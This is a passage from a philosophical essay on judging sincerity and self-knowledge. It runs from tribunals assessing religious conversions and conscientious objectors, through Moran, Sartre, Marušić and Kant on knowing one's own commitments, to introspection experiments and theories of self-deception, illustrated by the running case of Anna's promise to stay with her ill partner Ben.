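Most of this evidence is harder to use when a refugee changes religion after arriving. A Muslim who leaves Iran and becomes a Christian in Germany may face persecution if he returns, but he cannot show years of Christian practice from before he had anything to gain. He will probably attend a course, ask for baptism and get a letter from his pastor whether he is sincere or pretending.

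The UN refugee agency's 2004 guidelines on religion-based claims call for a rigorous examination of such conversions. They advise officials to ask how the claimant discovered the new religion, whether he had become dissatisfied with the old one, and what evidence there is that he takes part in the new one. They also advise caution about tests of religious knowledge, since what believers know varies with their education, age and sex. A devout man who can barely read may fail a quiz about the sacraments that anyone who has studied for it could pass. The guidelines recommend open questions about what the religion means to the claimant over such quizzes. Open questions are fairer to uneducated believers, but they favour people who are good at talking about themselves, and a claimant can rehearse a conversion story too.

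The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Fathi* (2018), which concerned an Iranian in Bulgaria who said he had become a Christian. It ruled that he did not have to provide statements or documents on every aspect of religion, but did have to make his claim credible. Authorities should consider, among other things, how he acquired his beliefs and how he understands and lives them.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in a 2020 order that judges must accept a church's decision that a convert is a member, but may decide for themselves whether practising the faith is essential to his religious identity. The pastor's opinion of the convert's sincerity does not bind them. In effect, they have to judge how much the faith would matter to him if he returned to his home country, which is close to what Ben wants to know about Anna.

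The convert's sincerity may not settle whether he needs protection. If the authorities in his home country would punish him for his baptism, he is in danger whether or not he believes. Under the UN guidelines, self-serving acts do not support a claim if everyone, including those authorities, would recognize them as self-serving and no serious harm would follow. An official may therefore need to know more about how the authorities would view the baptism than about what the convert believes.

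American appeals courts review asylum decisions with some deference, as the Supreme Court did in Witmer's case. Wang cites a 2006 case in which an immigration judge doubted an applicant's religious sincerity, and the appeals court found that substantial evidence supported the judge's finding. This standard is stricter than the one applied to Witmer, but it still allows two judges to reach opposite conclusions about the same convert without either being overruled.

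### Choosing between two mistakes

None of these bodies can wait for proof, so they risk rejecting a sincere claimant or accepting an insincere one. Ben's rule for the care home applies here too. If *A* is the harm of a wrongful acceptance and *R* the harm of a wrongful rejection, they should accept a claimant whose chance of being sincere is above *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If a board thinks the two mistakes equally bad, it should accept claimants who are more likely than not to be sincere. Witmer, who has a 20 per cent chance of being sincere in the example, would lose unless the board thought that forcing a sincere objector to fight was more than four times as bad as excusing a fraud. Rejecting a sincere convert who would face torture at home may be nine times as bad as accepting a fraud, and the threshold would then be a 10 per cent chance of sincerity.

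A tribunal that rejects fewer sincere claimants will usually accept more frauds, and vice versa. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claimants are sincere. A strict tribunal that accepts 70 per cent of the sincere claimants and 10 per cent of the frauds will reject 210 sincere people and accept 30 frauds. A lenient one that accepts 95 per cent of the sincere claimants and half of the frauds will reject 35 sincere people and accept 150 frauds. The lenient tribunal does less harm unless accepting a fraud is at least about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a sincere person.

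Some judges would not test sincerity at all. In the Hobby Lobby case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that courts should not evaluate it. Chapman objects that insincere claims harm the government, third parties and religious liberty itself. If judges suspect fraud but feel unable to say so, they may judge other parts of a claim more harshly, and sincere people will lose as well.

Legislators can also replace the question of sincerity with facts that a court can check. Under American bankruptcy law, creditors can sometimes recover money that a debtor gave away before going bankrupt. Adams and Barmore explain that Congress in effect presumes a religious donation to be sincere if it is below 15 per cent of the debtor's income or fits his past giving. But a calculating debtor can learn the rule and give 14 per cent.

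Wang argues that American courts hardly test sincerity in practice. He examined 291 federal appeals under two religious-freedom statutes and found that the courts treated the claimant as sincere in 93 per cent of them. The courts found 19 per cent of claimants without a lawyer insincere, but only 2.4 per cent of those with one. Wang thinks people without lawyers often lose because they don't know what to write in a complaint. Lawyers may also turn away clients they don't believe, which would make the clients they accept more sincere on average. His figures can't separate these explanations.

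These figures also don't show how often the courts were right. In many of the cases the government never disputed sincerity, so the judges did not have to decide whether the claimant was sincere. A court that judged everyone correctly would accept 93 per cent of claimants if 93 per cent were sincere, but it would have the same acceptance rate if it rejected seven in every hundred at random.

Unlike researchers in lie-detection experiments, tribunals rarely find out who lied. An official who rejects a convert may never hear what happened to him after he went home. Even news that the convert no longer prays would be ambiguous, since he may be afraid to. If the official accepts him and he stops going to church a year later, he may have lied at the hearing, or he may have been sincere and since lost his faith.

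## How far an agent can know its own commitment

When Anna lies awake wondering whether she meant her promise, she can ask herself, and she seems not to need outside evidence like the draft board's file and interview or what Ben's sister saw from the stairs. Her question may be "What do I intend?" or "Will I in fact stay?", and she can answer one without answering the other.

### Making up one's mind

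The philosopher Gareth Evans described how people answer questions about their own beliefs by thinking about what the beliefs are about. If somebody asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, just as you would if asked whether there will be a war. You don't search your mind for an opinion. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about its subject. Your belief that a war is coming is still a different fact from the war, and you know that you could be wrong about the war. Evans's account of belief contrasts with the natural thought that Anna finds out what she intends by looking inward, as she might notice that her foot hurts.

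Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that Anna may answer a question about herself by thinking about something else, because her beliefs and intentions are up to her. She treats "What do I intend?" as "What am I to do?", and answers it by making up her mind. So she thinks about Ben, their daughter and the years ahead. If she concludes that she will stay, she intends to stay, and she knows this without gathering evidence about herself. It would be odd for Ben to respond to "I will stay" by asking for her evidence. If he asked "Why?", she would give reasons for staying, not reasons for expecting herself to stay. Her first-person authority then depends more on her mind being hers to make up than on her having the best view of it.

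Moran's example of a patient in therapy shows what is missing when someone knows her own mind only by observing it. The evidence and her analyst's interpretation of it have convinced her that she feels betrayed by a parent who died. Yet when she asks herself whether her parent betrayed her, she answers no. She can report the feeling correctly, but she cannot express it as her own view of what her parent did, and more accurate observation would not help. Similarly, Anna could infer from her hospital visits and the post she refused that she must intend to stay, but Ben would not find it very reassuring to hear that she had worked this out from her own behaviour.

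One objection is that people don't reason their way into most of what they feel. Anna, for example, never deliberated about whether to love Ben. Moran can accept this, because he claims only that attitudes can be assessed by reasons, even when reasons did not produce them. A man who can't get rid of his irrational fear of spiders still understands that it is fair to ask whether there is anything to be afraid of.

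A more serious objection is that making a decision is different from knowing that one has made it. Anna may conclude that she ought to stay, and believe she has decided to, without having formed any intention that will get her out of bed at three in the morning. Moran treats transparency as an ideal that people can fall short of, and thinks that someone who is unaware of her own intention probably has a divided one. So his account gives Anna good grounds for confidence in ordinary cases, but no guarantee.

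It also helps less than she might hope with the question keeping her awake, whether she *meant* it when she spoke to Ben that evening. If she thinks about Ben and concludes that she will stay, she has learnt what she intends now, but she may have formed that intention only a minute ago. To find out what she intended that evening, she has to rely on memory, like any other witness.

Anna also can't make certain that she has decided to stay by asking herself repeatedly. Moran compares this to a man who flips a coin to settle a question, then flips it again "to make sure". Neither flip settles the question for him. Similarly, if Anna has to keep checking whether she has really decided to stay, she probably hasn't decided yet.

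### Sartre's gambler

A decision that settles what Anna intends tonight may not influence what she does next year. In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, an extract from *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who has freely and sincerely decided to quit but loses his resolve when he comes near the gaming table. Sartre rejects the explanation moralists would give, that the sight of the table has revived a craving which overpowers the resolution. He thinks the gambler still sees himself as not wanting to play and looks to his resolution for help, but it has become something he remembers having made. The day before, gambling seemed forbidden because it threatened to ruin him and disappoint his family. He now has to make himself feel that fear again, and he sees that "nothing prevents me from gambling".

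Sartre calls the gambler's feeling anguish and distinguishes it from fear. A walker on a cliff path is afraid that a stone will give way under him. He feels anguish when it occurs to him that he could throw himself over. Soldiers fear the bombardment but feel anguish when they wonder whether they will hold out. Anna can be afraid of what the illness will do to Ben, and the neurologist may be able to calm her by telling her more about it, but he can't tell her how she will treat Ben when it happens.

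Sartre surely exaggerates when he says that a past resolution is totally ineffective. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So earlier intentions do affect later behaviour, though behaviour changed much less than intentions did. Frankfurt's Luther, who could not bring himself to recant, is also hard to reconcile with Sartre's view. Sartre would probably say that Luther was free to recant and kept choosing not to. Anna may find these two descriptions hard to tell apart in her own case, because in the hall she might have had no way to know whether she *could* not leave or *would* not.

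Moran thinks Sartre gives the wrong reason for the gambler's trouble. People are often aware of one another's resolutions without finding them flimsy. Hume's prisoner finds his gaoler so obstinate that he would rather try to break through the walls. The gambler goes wrong by trying to rely on his own will as the prisoner relies on the gaoler's. His resolution exists only as long as he stands by it, so if he looks to it for support instead of to his reasons for quitting, he has already begun to give it up. Ben can treat Anna's resolve as a fact about her and estimate its strength, but if Anna did only that, her resolve would soon weaken.

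Moran adds that a person can evade responsibility in two opposite ways. She can dismiss her record ("I know I've let you down before, but I've put all that behind me") or use it as an excuse ("You know what I'm like, so plan accordingly"). Both remarks could be accurate, but the second is in some ways worse, because she presents something she will do as something that will happen to her.

### Promising against the evidence

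*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) develops this into a dilemma about promises. A couple are about to promise to spend their lives together. They know the divorce rate, and nothing they know about themselves sets them apart from other couples who were just as committed. If they believe they will stay together, they believe it against the evidence, and their wedding photographer, who knows the same statistics, shouldn't believe it. If they don't believe it, Marušić thinks their promise is insincere, because "I promise to stay" makes the same promise as "I will stay, I promise", and nobody can sincerely say "I will stay" without believing it.

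This is more demanding than Searle's sincerity condition, under which a promiser need only intend to do what she promises. Marušić points out that if a friend's train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time, you can't sincerely say outright that he will be on time. By the same standard, a bride who thought her marriage had a 66 per cent chance of lasting could not sincerely promise to stay for life.

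A person might promise only to try. Addressing Marshall in *Evidence, Agency, and Bad Faith*, Marušić asks readers to imagine saying "I promise to try to be faithful to you" to someone they love, and suggests that the promise would ring hollow. Promising to try to meet someone at two o'clock makes sense, because the train may be late. But nothing can prevent a person from being faithful, so she can fail only by ceasing to try. If she promises merely to try, she suggests that she may give up, while making it sound as if something might prevent her from being faithful. Marušić finds this close to what Sartre called bad faith.

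Another way out is Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people know what they are going to do by deciding to do it. Someone who decides in a café to have an espresso knows that she will have one, without working it out from what she usually orders. Marušić has some sympathy with this, but thinks it fails when the action is difficult. If you do a long sum correctly and then learn that people like you often make mistakes in such sums, you no longer know the answer. In the same way, given the divorce statistics, the couple don't know that they will stay together.

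Marušić's own answer starts from two ways a person can settle what she will do. She can predict it from the evidence, or decide it in light of her reasons for acting. On his view, she should decide when the matter is up to her, and if it is reasonable for her to make a promise, it is also reasonable for her to believe that she will keep it. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) makes the slightly more cautious claim that her reasons for acting partly determine whether the belief is rational.

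Much therefore depends on what is up to her. Marušić proposes that something is up to a person if she could fail to do it only because she stopped trying. Getting into Yale Law School is not up to an applicant, since her best effort may not be good enough. Staying with Ben is up to Anna, except in cases where he leaves her. Marušić sets those cases aside because everyone at a wedding takes it for granted that the vow does not cover them. In his view, her belief that she will stay still aims at the truth, because she can make it true. His answer therefore does not permit wishful thinking in general. Nobody may believe in God merely because it would be good if God existed, since God's existence is not up to the believer.

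Marušić thinks Anna should take the statistics into account. In the interview with Marshall, he imagines a runner who has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place in a marathon by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of actually running. A bookmaker would multiply the two and give her a 64 per cent chance of running. The runner should treat the two chances differently. She has to make her plans conditional on winning a place, but she can't make her decision to run conditional on running. She can use the 20 per cent chance of not running to judge how hard it will be, and so whether it is worth the effort and how much she must train. Anna could respond in the same way to learning that many people leave partners who are chronically ill, for example by joining a carers' group before she needs one.

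### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists about promising hold that it is irresponsible to promise to do something when the evidence shows a significant chance that one won't do it. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend this view with cases in which promising to try seems exactly right. When her daughter begs her to promise a gold medal, an Olympic luger promises to try. Marušić can agree that this is right, because winning a medal is not up to the luger. But a child in the confessional who promises to try never to lie again is also behaving well, although nothing outside her could force her to lie. She is fully committed to honesty but knows that hardly anyone goes through life without telling a lie.

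Marušić's main example in his 2013 paper is someone whose lover is leaving for a war and who considers promising to wait. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that she may know something that sets her apart from the many people who break such promises. She may have a plan for staying faithful that differs from those that usually fail, or private knowledge of how strong the relationship is. In that case her promise does not go against the evidence. If she knows nothing of the kind, they think she is wrong to invite her lover to rely on her. They accept an exception for emergencies, such as promising to catch a child who must jump from a burning building. They would also allow her more freedom if she were only deciding to wait, since nobody need rely on a private decision. *The Promising Puzzle* similarly holds that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that our evidence often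 supports the belief that we will succeed where many others have failed.

Treating the evidence only as a measure of difficulty can also lead an agent to decide badly. A gambler who wants to quit can ask casinos to ban him. If he thinks only about how hard quitting will be, he may reasonably prefer to rely on willpower, as some people prefer to climb a mountain without a guide. He ought to request the ban because he will probably fail without it, so he has to predict his own behaviour to decide well.

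The evidentialists seem to have the stronger argument about what Anna may tell Ben, and Marušić has a good point about how she should think of her own part. But for verification, it matters more that both sides agree Anna doesn't know she will stay. Marušić says the evidence prevents her from knowing it, though she may believe it anyway, and so may someone who trusts her. But Ben should give up the place in the care home only if the chance that she stays is above 80 per cent, and he can't tell from Anna's decision to stay whether it is. To protect him in case she leaves, she could say, "I'm staying, but keep the place." Marušić might hear a lack of seriousness in this, as he does in a smoker who says he has quit but keeps his table in the smoking section, but the smoker is only hedging for himself.

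### Kant on hidden motives

Anna may also want to know why she intends to stay, and she can't settle that by deciding. Kant doubted that anyone could be sure of their own motives. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that even when the keenest self-examination finds no motive except duty strong enough to explain a good act and the sacrifice it required, we can't be certain that a secret impulse of self-love was not the real cause. We like to flatter ourselves with a nobler motive than we had. Anna may go over her refusal of the post abroad and find only concern for Ben, when dread of her mother's contempt could have moved her. Unlike Ben's sister, she has a reason to overlook that dread, because she would like to believe her motive was nobler.

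Kant sounds much more confident in his 1791 essay on theodicy, the attempt to justify God in the face of evil. He argues that a person can be mistaken and so cannot always vouch for the truth of what he says, but can and must vouch for his truthfulness, because he is immediately conscious of it. Kant's model is Job, who says what he thinks about his suffering, while his friends profess pious explanations that they hope will please God. The two passages are compatible, because Kant thinks we can know whether we are saying what we take to be true, but cannot know with certainty what moved us to act.

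Kant is writing about professions of belief, but the distinction applies to Anna's promise too. She can vouch that she is telling Ben what she takes herself to intend, which is all that sincerity requires on the definition used here. But Kant also holds that someone who professes a belief without looking into himself to see whether he holds it is lying, even if he never notices a conflict. If Anna said "whatever happens" because people say that, and never asked herself whether she meant that much, she would not meet his standard.

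In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant calls the depths of the human heart unfathomable, yet he also says that the first command of all duties to oneself is to know one's heart and whether the source of one's actions is pure. Owen Ware argues in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge* (2009) that both claims can be true, because the duty requires honest scrutiny, in which conscience has a part, and not certainty about one's fundamental disposition. Kant himself says that people have a duty to strive for moral perfection but not to reach it in this life.

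Self-examination can find a bad motive, even though it can't establish that there is none. This is a reply to the objection that scrutiny may only produce more refined flattery if nobody can tell when it has succeeded. If Anna remembers rehearsing how she would tell her mother about refusing the post, she has learnt something about why she refused it. If she finds nothing discreditable, she has learnt less, though perhaps still something if she searched hard and has owned up to worse before.

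### Experiments on reasons

Unlike Kant, psychologists can arrange the cause of a choice and then ask people to explain it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Twelve per cent chose the leftmost pair, 17 and 31 per cent chose the next two, and 40 per cent chose the rightmost. No shopper mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all of them denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments, and instead explain their choices with plausible theories, often the same ones an onlooker would give.

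The conclusion was controversial from the start. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the experimenters had compared many people, whereas each shopper saw only her own case and so could not have seen that position mattered. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse. If so, a shopper who said that she had compared the quality was right about what she did, and position mattered only because it set the order. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, found that people choosing between options with several features could report fairly accurately how they had weighed those features. Anna may therefore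 know quite well that Ben's illness counted for more with her than the salary, but she is less likely to know whether she would have decided differently if her mother had not rung that morning.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations more directly, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three times, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting suspicions they voiced later. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Of those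 who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said afterwards that they would have noticed such a trick.

Some participants may have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it. Choosing between strangers' faces is also trivial compared with Anna's promise. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them on the page. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

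The participants seem to have done much the same thing Evans described. When the experimenter asked why they had chosen a face, they looked at the face in front of them and said what was attractive about it. This is a sensible way to find out what they think of it now, but a poor way to find out why they picked up a photograph a minute ago. Anna does the same if she answers "Why did I promise?" by listing reasons to stay.

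Explaining an attitude can also change it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about their political opinions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for those answers. If Ben's sister presses Anna to explain why she is so glad to have given up the post, explaining may make Anna somewhat gladder, and the sister will have helped to produce the feeling she was trying to check.

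### Experiments on forecasts

Other experiments compare what people predict they will do with what people actually do. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 2000) reports several. Before a charity sale of daffodils, 83 per cent of a group of students said that they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to do so. When the sale took place, 43 per cent bought one, so the students had overestimated others by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40. In another experiment, people who imagined receiving $5 predicted that they would give $2.44 of it to charity and that others would give $1.83. People who actually received the money gave an average of $1.53.

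A person's forecasts about herself can still be useful. In a later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's forecasts about themselves were too favourable on average, more so than their forecasts about others, but were better at distinguishing those who would do a thing from those who would not. If Anna became less sure that she would stay, Ben should take notice, even though her confidence was probably too high to begin with.

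Couples do much the same as the students. Baker and Emery (1993), in *When Every Relationship Is Above Average*, questioned 137 people who were applying for a marriage licence. Their median estimate was that half of American couples would divorce, which was about right at the time, but their median estimate of their own chance of divorce was zero. D'Cruz and Kalef would presumably call this wishful thinking, since few of the applicants can have had evidence that their risk was zero. Marušić could say that an applicant who answers "zero" is declaring a decision rather than estimating a risk. The applicants may well have been expressing resolve as much as making a forecast. That is a reason not to call them foolish, but their answers would still mislead anyone who used them as forecasts.

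In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions About Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked students how long their relationships would last, and asked the students' room-mates and parents the same question. The students were more optimistic and more confident than either group, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate. However, the students' assessments of the *quality* of their relationships were better predictors of which ones would last than the observers' assessments were. The students therefore had better evidence than the observers but made less use of it in their forecasts. Ben's sister might do best to ask Anna how things are between her and Ben, and then make the forecast herself.

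Whether an onlooker knows better also depends on what she is judging. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Simine Vazire (2010) compared 165 people's ratings of themselves, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with how they did in laboratory tests. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did. Their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and everyone was about equally good at judging how talkative they were. Vazire suggests that people judge themselves better than observers do when a trait is hard to see from outside, and worse when they badly want to have it. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, Sun and Vazire (2019) compared people's reports of their everyday behaviour with recordings of it. People had less insight into how kind and considerate they were being than into how outgoing they were being.

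Vazire's explanation suggests how well Anna would judge herself, though Vazire did not test loyalty. Anna's dread of the coming winter is hard for anyone else to see, so she is probably the best judge of it. But others can see how patient she is with Ben every day, and she very much wants to be patient, so his sister may judge her patience better than she does.

None of these experiments found that people didn't know what they intended at the time. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked, and most of the students who said they would buy a daffodil probably did intend to buy one. People were wrong about why they had chosen something or what they would do weeks later. The experiment with reversed moral statements comes closest to an exception, since it suggests that some people's views are less settled than they sound. Even so, it is hard to believe that Anna would not notice if someone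 replaced "I will stay" with "I will leave".

So of the things Ben wants to know, the experiments cast the least doubt on Anna's sincerity. They cast more on her account of where her resolve came from, on which its authenticity partly depends, and the most on her claim that nothing could ever make her go. If Anna tells Ben tonight that she intends to stay, he has little to gain by checking with his sister, but he should do so if Anna tells him that she will still be patient with him in ten years.

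## Self-deception and sincere error about oneself

Ben can usually take Anna's word for what she intends tonight, unless she has a strong motive to be wrong about it. Suppose she does. Since the diagnosis, she has spent several evenings looking at flats for one person and has worked out what rent she could pay on her own salary. She tells herself the flats are for Ben's sister, who may move closer, but she has never sent the sister any of the advertisements. She has no resolve to stay, and in a small way she has begun to leave. Yet when she tells Ben that she will stay whatever happens, she is not aware of saying anything untrue.

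People can also be wrong about themselves without any motive. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, imagines Michael, who believes and says that he likes cherries but actually dislikes them. Michael will probably discover his mistake the next time he eats one, but Anna will not discover hers so easily, because she has a reason to misread whatever would correct her. Philosophers have found it hard to explain how anyone can be in Anna's position.

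### The two paradoxes

A dealer who deceives a customer about a car knows that the gearbox is failing and deliberately gets the customer to believe that it is sound. If Anna deceives herself in the same way, she has to know the truth and deliberately get herself to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result from this.

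The static paradox concerns her state of mind. Let *p* be "I intend to stay". As the deceiver Anna believes that *p* is false, and as the deceived she believes that it is true, so she believes both *p* and not-*p*. This is less absurd than it sounds, because believing two contradictory things is not the same as believing a contradiction. If *B* stands for "Anna believes that", then

$$B(p) \wedge B(\neg p) \;\not\Rightarrow\; B(p \wedge \neg p)$$

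Anna might believe that the clinic is closed on Mondays and also, while filling in the calendar, believe that Ben has an appointment there on Monday. But it seems impossible for her to keep believing both once she notices the conflict, and to deceive herself she would have to notice it.

The dynamic paradox is that to carry out her plan to deceive herself, Anna would have to know the plan, but knowing it would make it fail, just as the dealer's trick fails on a customer who knows about it.

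A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, but most think that it obviously happens and that something is wrong with the comparison to the dealer. One way to save the comparison is to spread the deception over time. The encyclopedia's example is an official who destroys the records of her crimes and forges innocent ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later, she has forgotten, and the forgeries convince her that she is innocent. She never held both beliefs at once. The story is coherent, but few people deceive themselves by forgetting. A scholar can read an accurate and damning rejection letter and decide on the spot that his article is excellent. Anna reassures Ben on Wednesday, only a day after looking at flats.

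### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson divides the mind at a single time, but only by a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart. Some earlier philosophers had supposed that the deceiving part has beliefs and plans of its own, rather like a second person. Davidson thinks there must be a boundary because the unwelcome belief helps to produce the welcome one. On this account, Anna works at believing that she will stay because she realises that she is leaving and cannot bear what that implies about her. The realisation remains and gives her a continuing reason to believe the opposite, but she never considers the two beliefs together.

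This would explain why Anna avoids the truth so skilfully. She closes the laptop when Ben comes in, and she changes the subject when his sister mentions moving. Someone who had no idea the flats mattered would not know what to avoid.

However, Davidson's boundary explains how two beliefs can coexist, but it explains less well what keeps them apart. Sartre raised a similar difficulty for Freud, who thought that a censor keeps painful ideas out of consciousness. The censor must recognise an idea to keep it out, so it must know what it is hiding, and the paradox returns inside the censor. Davidson's boundary is not an agent, so he avoids the objection in that form, but he still has to explain why Anna closes the laptop at the right moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that a theory of self-deception should use only divisions of the mind that ordinary behaviour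 already requires. Some experiments suggest that people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, which would help Davidson, but psychologists dispute those experiments and philosophers dispute whether they apply to self-deception.

### Mele's account without a plan

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks the comparison with the dealer creates the puzzle. In *Real self-deception* (1997), he denies that people who deceive themselves typically intend to do so or hold both beliefs. In his view, a person can be deceived about something simply by having a false belief about it. It is self-deception if her motives led her to that belief by distorting how she handled the evidence.

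Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives six conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that *p*:

1. The belief is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats evidence that bears, or seems to bear, on *p*.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not by some fluke.
4. The evidence she has supports not-*p* better than it supports *p*.
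5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-*p*.
6. She arrives at the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly thinks that she has conducted that reasoning properly.

Mele added the last two conditions to satisfy critics, but he does not think every case must meet them. In his view, an author who misreads a referee's report because he hopes the rejection was unfair is self-deceived even if he never feels a doubt.

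Anna meets all six. Her belief that she intends to stay is false, perhaps because she concluded that she ought to stay and mistook that conclusion for a decision to stay. Mele describes four ways in which a wish can distort evidence, and Anna could do all four. She decides that the flats do not count against her belief, because they are for Ben's sister. She takes her sums about rent as a sign that she is planning responsibly for the family. She thinks often about the hospital visits and seldom about the evenings at the laptop. She talks things over with the friend who admires her and avoids the one who helped her leave her last partner. She has enough doubt to lie awake, and she reasons about it at length. She does not need a plan to deceive herself at any step, and she thinks she is trying to find out the truth.

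But people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. To explain why only some wishes distort belief, Mele draws on a psychological theory that people test ideas mainly to avoid the mistakes that would harm them most. If Anna wrongly decides that she is leaving, she accuses herself of something shameful without reason. If she wrongly decides that she is staying, she feels no immediate harm. So she will demand much more evidence that she is leaving than that she is staying. Suppose she accepts that she is staying once she is 60 per cent sure, but would accept that she is leaving only at 95 per cent (the numbers are invented). On the night of the diagnosis she was 65 per cent sure that she would stay, so she stopped asking. By spring, a fair-minded reader of her evidence would be 85 per cent sure that she is leaving, but Anna still hasn't changed her mind.

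The theory also explains why some people deceive themselves into beliefs they hate. A jealous husband may dread being made a fool of so much that he decides on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Similarly, if Anna were over-scrupulous, she could be fully resolved to stay and still talk herself into believing that she does not mean it.

If Mele is right, Ben may have a way to weaken Anna's self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and easily persuades himself that its makers do not exploit farmers. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility if he were wrong, he would examine the evidence more carefully. If Anna were already certain, she would buy the ground-floor house whether or not her certainty was justified. But being asked to put her savings into it might make her reconsider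 whether she is staying, because a mistake would now be expensive for her too. Her hesitation would give Ben evidence that her promise did not, but only modest evidence, because people who are committed to their partners also hesitate before they buy houses.

### Does she know?

Critics of Mele think he misses the conflict in the clearest cases of self-deception. The encyclopedia describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her marks, hurries away from her teacher, and leaves an email about her performance unopened. She feels a flash of dread at the thought of reading it. These critics think Ellen plainly knows she is failing.

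Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough. If Ellen thinks there is a good chance she is failing, and very much hopes she isn't, she has reason to avoid the email. A doctor who believes she does not have cancer may still write her will and send unusually affectionate letters because she thinks she might have it. A similar suspicion would be enough to explain Anna's closed laptop.

Suspicion does not explain every case, however. If Anna had signed a lease and paid the deposit from an account that Ben does not know about, it would be hard to deny that she knows she is leaving. But then it is doubtful that she is deceived at all. She may merely be refusing to think about something she believes. Eric Funkhouser and others suggest that she is instead wrong about her own beliefs. On their view, she does not believe that she is staying, but she believes that she believes it, which is why she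 can say it with a clear conscience. Others think that a person can be partway between believing something and not believing it, so there is sometimes no definite answer as to whether she believes it.

Mele's account seems to fit better if Anna only looks at flats, since it explains what she does without supposing any hidden knowledge. If she has the lease, we need an account closer to Davidson's. Ben doesn't need to settle which account applies if he only wants to know whether to rely on her, because in both cases she has no resolve to stay. The question matters more if he wants to know whether she has been honest with him.

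### Is Anna sincere?

Anna's promise is insincere under Searle's sincerity condition because she lacks the intention it expresses. His condition has the advantage that if Ben knew that her promise was sincere, he would know that she intends to stay. Its disadvantage is that people can be insincere without knowing it, however hard they try to be honest, as Michael is about the cherries.

The condition also has strange results when people try to lie and fail. Eriksson imagines Sara, who wants to sabotage an ice-cream factory that admits only people who love ice cream. She believes she dislikes vanilla, and she says "yummy" to deceive the guards. But she likes vanilla without knowing it, so her words express a liking she has and count as sincere. Similarly, suppose Anna thinks she has decided to go in the spring and, just to get through the evening, promises Ben that she will stay. She is already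 resolved to stay, and will discover this when she tries to pack. Her promise is sincere by Searle's condition, though she meant to deceive Ben.

Michael Ridge's definition reverses both verdicts. For him, a speaker is sincere if she believes she is in the state of mind she believes her words express. The second "believes" covers people who misunderstand their own words, such as a man who says "sorry" because he is ashamed and thinks the word expresses shame. Anna believes that she intends to stay and that her words express this, so she is sincere. But her sincerity no longer assures Ben that the intention exists. Eriksson notes another odd consequence: very young children may be unable to speak sincerely, because they do not yet have beliefs about their own minds.

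If Anna's mind is divided as Davidson describes, Ridge's definition has a problem, because it would count her as sincere even though she is arguably lying. She would be sincere because she believes that she intends to stay, but she also believes that she doesn't. Augustine's definition of lying, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Insincerity* sets it out, requires a speaker to say something she believes to be false and to intend her hearer to believe it. Anna believes that what she tells Ben is false, and she wants him to believe it.

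Andreas Stokke avoids this result by considering only the speaker's conscious attitudes. On his account, an utterance is insincere if it communicates something that does not correspond to them. Anna is conscious only of intending to stay, so she is sincere, whatever else she believes. But she can then plan her departure in detail and remain sincere as long as she keeps the plan out of her mind, which seems too lenient in the case where she has the lease.

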